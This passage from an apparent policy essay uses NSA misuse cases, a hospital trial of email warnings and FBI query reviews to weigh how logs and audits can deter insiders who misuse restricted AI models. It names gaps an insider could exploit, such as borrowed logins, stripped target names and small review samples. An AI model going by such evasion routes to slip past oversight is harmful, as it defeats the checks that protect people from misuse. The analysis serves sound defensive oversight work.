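| Civilian in the US, on an intelligence target's relative | 2008 | An audit the same year |
| Service member abroad, on his wife | 2009 | An audit the same year |
| Service member abroad, on a country's phone numbers, to learn its language | 2009 | An audit the same year |

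Audits found four of the cases. The compliance office found a fifth and may also have used logs. Five others were discovered through confessions or lie detector tests, and one through a tip. The letter does not say how the employee's agency discovered the remaining case.

When the audits caught misuse, they caught it quickly. The service member who looked up his former girlfriend on his first day with access, and said he wanted to practice, was noticed by a reviewer within four days. But the man who searched for his girlfriend's number in 2004 kept it secret for seven years, and the man who listened to women's calls for about five years was caught only because one of the women suspected he was listening and told another government employee.

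Auditing seems to have improved. None of the five cases that began before 2005 is known to have been discovered by an audit or the compliance office, but five of the six that began later were. The remaining case has no date. Some misuse from after 2005 may still have been undiscovered in 2013, so the 12 cases are a minimum, and nobody can tell from them what share of misuse the audits caught.

A bank or software company that uses a restricted AI model would probably catch a smaller share of deliberate misuse than the NSA did. Lie detector tests helped expose at least three of the NSA's 12 cases, and few private employers can use them. Victims of misused AI access are also less likely to report it. A woman may notice that her boyfriend knows what she said on the phone, but a company whose server is attacked has no obvious way to tell which model helped write the exploit or who asked for it.

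The penalties were often weak. Seven of the 12 people retired or resigned before their agency could discipline them, and the letter mentions no prosecutions. Three of the four people caught by audits were service members, who could not simply resign. Two were demoted and lost half their pay for two months, and the third lost access to classified information. A colleague who heard about the civilian cases might have concluded that people who were caught could avoid punishment by leaving.

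The man who searched for his girlfriend's number in 2004 also tried his own home number. The system checked numbers before running a search and blocked this one because it belonged to an American, whereas an audit could only have found the search afterward. The same check allowed his girlfriend's number because she was a foreigner.

### A warning email at a hospital

A hospital trial compared employees who were questioned with similar employees who weren't, which neither the FBI nor the NSA did. Hospital staff can often open the records of patients they don't treat, because any nurse may need any file in an emergency. Some use this access to look up relatives, colleagues or neighbors.

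*Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access to Protected Health Information* (JAMA Network Open, 2022) studied 444 employees of a large academic medical center whom monitoring software had caught opening records without authorization. The hospital emailed a warning to 219 of them, chosen at random. Four of the warned employees (2 percent) opened records without authorization again, compared with 90 of the 225 (40 percent) who got no email.

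A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Both groups worked under the same monitoring, so recording their behavior can't explain the difference. The warned employees changed their behavior because they learned that somebody had noticed it. The result also helps explain why the FBI's early records prevented so little, since many employees had no reason to think anyone would ask about a particular search.

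The trial was limited to a single hospital, where most offenders were probably curious rather than determined to do harm. A nurse who opens a neighbor's file gains little from doing it again and could lose a career. Someone who sells records to criminals has more reason to continue and might respond to a warning by borrowing a colleague's login. The software would then wrongly show that the warned employee had stopped. The trial also included only people who had already been caught once, so it doesn't show whether monitoring prevents first offenses.

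That last limit matters most for dangerous AI models. A hospital employee who looks at one file and then stops usually does little harm. But if a tester uses a model to write one exploit and sells it, a warning the next morning comes too late and gives the tester a reason to hide the evidence. A partner could still send automatic warnings for minor breaches, such as using the restricted model for ordinary programming, and have somebody quietly investigate signs of serious breaches.

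### What has to be in place for logs to work

Logs reduced misuse in these cases when they identified the person who acted. The military could punish the service member who searched for his wife because the audit logs identified him, and the hospital knew whom to email. Neither response would have been possible if users had shared a credential. This condition is easy to meet for AI models, provided that a software agent's requests also include the name of the person who started it.

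The log also has to cover every way of using the system. The Justice Department's lawyers had no direct access to the FBI's search systems and worked from the FBI's weekly lists, which did not show use of the filter. They learned about such features by watching employees use the system. A developer that reviews a partner's logs is in a similar position, so it should occasionally watch the partner's staff work, in case an internal chat tool or an agent passes requests to the model without recording who made them.

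Someone also has to read the log. The Justice Department's lawyers could check every search about an American only because there were so few, about 175 a week (9,089 in the year after the 2024 law). If 5,000 people each gave a restricted AI model one task per working day, they would produce about 1.25 million tasks a year, and reviewing them all at ten minutes each would take more than 100 full-time staff. Two or three people could check a random 2 percent. If an insider misused the model for ten tasks, there would be about an 18 percent chance that the sample included any of them, and the reviewer would still have to recognize the misuse. Software therefore has to choose most of the tasks that people review.

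The hardest condition to meet with an AI model is having a record of which work is authorized. An FBI reviewer can compare the name in a search with a case file, and a hospital can compare a patient's name with a nurse's assignments. In the NSA cases, the search term alone was often enough to show misuse, because a former girlfriend's email address, for example, had no connection to any task. A request to an AI model may contain no detail that reveals misuse, because attackers and defenders can ask for the same thing in the same words.

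A partner can still check some parts of a stated purpose. Before users start, it could require them to choose an approved test that has an end date and a list of the systems it covers. Software could then compare the addresses and code in each request with that list and alert a reviewer when they don't match. This would catch a bank's tester who named another bank's server, but not one who removed the name and pasted in only the relevant code. It would also do little about general questions, such as how to hide a program from antivirus software, because these have no particular target.

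The partner could also compare the model's answers with the finished work. If the log shows that the model wrote six working exploits during a test and the tester's report describes five, somebody should ask about the sixth. The tester may have a good explanation, such as that it was an early version that didn't work well. But the comparison wouldn't catch a tester who reports an exploit to the bank and also sells it before the bank repairs the flaw, because the log and the report would match.

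A written reason for access is useful even when nobody can fully verify it. The FBI's experience suggests that writing one makes people think, which helps with careless users. A malicious user will write a plausible reason, though a specific lie is easier to disprove later than a reason chosen from a menu. For a software agent, one reason can cover the whole task, as it can for a batch at the FBI. But the approver needs to see how many systems the task will involve, because one bad approval can lead to many improper requests.

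Without judging anyone's purpose, a company could set its programming tools to use an ordinary model unless the user selects the restricted one. Employees would then send fewer requests to the dangerous model by accident, and its log would be shorter and easier to read. A determined insider would still select the restricted model, but would have more trouble claiming later that it was a mistake.

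Users must expect somebody to act on what the log shows, but they shouldn't have to fear losing access over an honest mistake. The FBI has started to handle simple typing errors through a faster process, and one of its field offices found that staff liked having lawyers approve all their searches because the approval protected them if someone later objected. An AI developer's partners could offer testers the same protection by approving unusual tests in advance. If an employee is suspected of deliberate misuse, the partner should finish its investigation and tell the developer the result even if the employee resigns. Otherwise the employee could soon be using the same model at another partner.
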